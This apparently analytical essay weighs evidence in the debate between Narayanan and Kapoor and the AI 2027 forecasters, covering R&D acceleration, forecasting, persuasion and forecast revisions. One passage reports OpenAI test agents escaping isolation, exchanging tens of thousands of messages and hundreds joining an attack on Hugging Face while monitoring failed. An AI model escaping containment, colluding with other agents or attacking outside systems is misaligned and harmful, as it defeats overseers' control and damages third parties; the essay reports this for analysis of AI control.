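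It is unclear whether this refutes the joint statement, which gave no figure for a "dramatic" acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and points out that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence that matters most to this dispute.

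The published part can be read in two ways. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's progress had only doubled. The employees may have exaggerated, and the model was too new to have affected most of the year. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect this gap if other steps hold research back. METR, which saw the removed analysis, reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

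The second development is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they escaped and launched the attack. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

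The agents acted without permission for days, which is some evidence against the claim that AI could not yet work autonomously for long periods. But their task was to hack, and breaking into a company does not show that they could do an ordinary job reliably. The incident is stronger evidence against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that controlling AI without alignment does not seem particularly hard, because isolation and monitoring, the kind of measures they recommend, both failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI applied the measures badly, but that would show only that control is possible, not that it is easy.

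The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. thezvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using about three hours of computing per question. OpenAI warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. If most of the proofs are correct, the prediction has already failed for mathematics, even though people chose the problems. It could still hold for sciences that depend on experiments, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be slowest.

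### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor originally predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interest. They thought trained people were already close to the best possible performance in both areas.

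The AI Futures Project saw no reason to put the limit there. It argued that someone in 1980 might have put the limit at professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at the best individual forecasters, and both would have been wrong. This is a good reason to doubt any confident claim about a limit. But those improvements came from better methods and teams of people, so they also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human ability grows with the tools people use.

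A system built by the London company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, and an AI has since won one of the Cups. These results are a real success against frequent forecasters, but they do not quite meet the wording of the prediction. Cup questions cover much more than geopolitics, luck affects who comes first in any single tournament, and most human competitors enter alone. A better test would give a trained team and an AI several hundred geopolitical questions and compare their average accuracy. The sides would also have to say in advance how large a difference is "meaningful", since the prediction was, by the essay's own account, imprecise on this point.

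The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results show that trained people are not close to the limit in persuasion generally, contrary to part of the reasoning behind the prediction.

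The prediction was only about getting people to act against their own interest. Giving to charity costs money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a similar test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, was not good evidence because people often donate willingly. So they did not invent this exception after seeing the new result. But they never said how large or unwelcome a sacrifice would count, and researchers could not ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm, so the prediction has survived partly because it is hard to test.

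### How each side takes new evidence

The authors of *AI 2027* have changed their forecasts several times, in both directions:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
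| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human researchers | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the forecasters expect it in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by citing faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. For the change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The forecasters calculated that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Kokotajlo had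 put the chance of such an acceleration at only about 4 per cent.

Their new forecast also departs from the joint statement, in which they had agreed a year earlier that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. They deserve credit for publishing forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. But no single date deserves much confidence, because their forecasts moved years later and then years earlier within 19 months.

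Narayanan and Kapoor have said that most news about capabilities should not change anyone's view of their thesis. In 2025 some readers moved towards it because GPT-5 had disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake. They said a breakthrough the next day should not count against the thesis either, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. Their position is consistent, but the evidence that most moves their opponents hardly moves them at all, which in Bayesian terms means that the two sides disagree about the likelihoods.

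They did name one exception in a footnote to their guide, where they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR found that people still directed Anthropic's research in late 2026, so that condition has not been met, but AI companies are closer to it than they were when the footnote appeared. The thesis could also fail if businesses and governments reorganised themselves around AI in two or three years, which would largely refute the claim that diffusion takes decades.

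### Which methods have helped

Agreed indicators would help most, because both sides would then know what to look for, but good ones are hard to find. METR measures how long a programming task takes a skilled person and whether an AI can complete it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what length of task would show that AI can replace programmers, or whether any would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

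Narayanan and Kapoor want measurements closer to real use. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also defends what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task and researchers describe what it did. It concedes that a single run is not rigorous and calls for rules for conducting and reporting such tests. Both sides could accept a reliability test based on Narayanan and Kapoor's example of booking a flight, if they agreed in advance how many failures to allow.

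Moderated conversations have helped people understand each other, which written replies often failed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor say they took part in eight to ten within a year. They found it easier to ask stupid questions when they knew someone would edit the recording before publishing it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil to debate, but found they agreed about much more than he had thought. They mainly differed over the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent.

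Public challenges are less useful. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate in 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he conceded that such debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had wanted one for other reasons. Guesses about motives do not help much either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but their wishes are not evidence about whether it is true.

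Bets make people state their claims precisely. Suppose Kokotajlo agreed to pay Erdil £35 if no such AI arrives before 2029, and Erdil agreed to pay £65 if it does. If Kokotajlo thinks the probability of its arrival is 50 per cent, he expects to gain 0.5 × 65 − 0.5 × 35 = £15. If Erdil thinks it is 20 per cent, he also expects to gain 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 65 = £15. Someone who expects a catastrophe may doubt he will ever enjoy his winnings, but the sceptic can pay him now and collect a larger sum later if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Bets are less useful when the two sides expect the same near-term events, as the participants in the 2025 workshop did.

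The most practical result so far is the joint statement's list of policies. Both sides want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, outside auditors to test their systems, and governments to employ people who understand AI. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and both think it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI rapidly in secret. Adopting these measures doesn't require settling the larger dispute, and several would produce evidence that bears on it. METR could measure Anthropic's progress only because the company gave it access.

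But the list does not cover the most urgent disagreement. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They warned in particular that restricting who can build powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more exposed if their safeguards failed.
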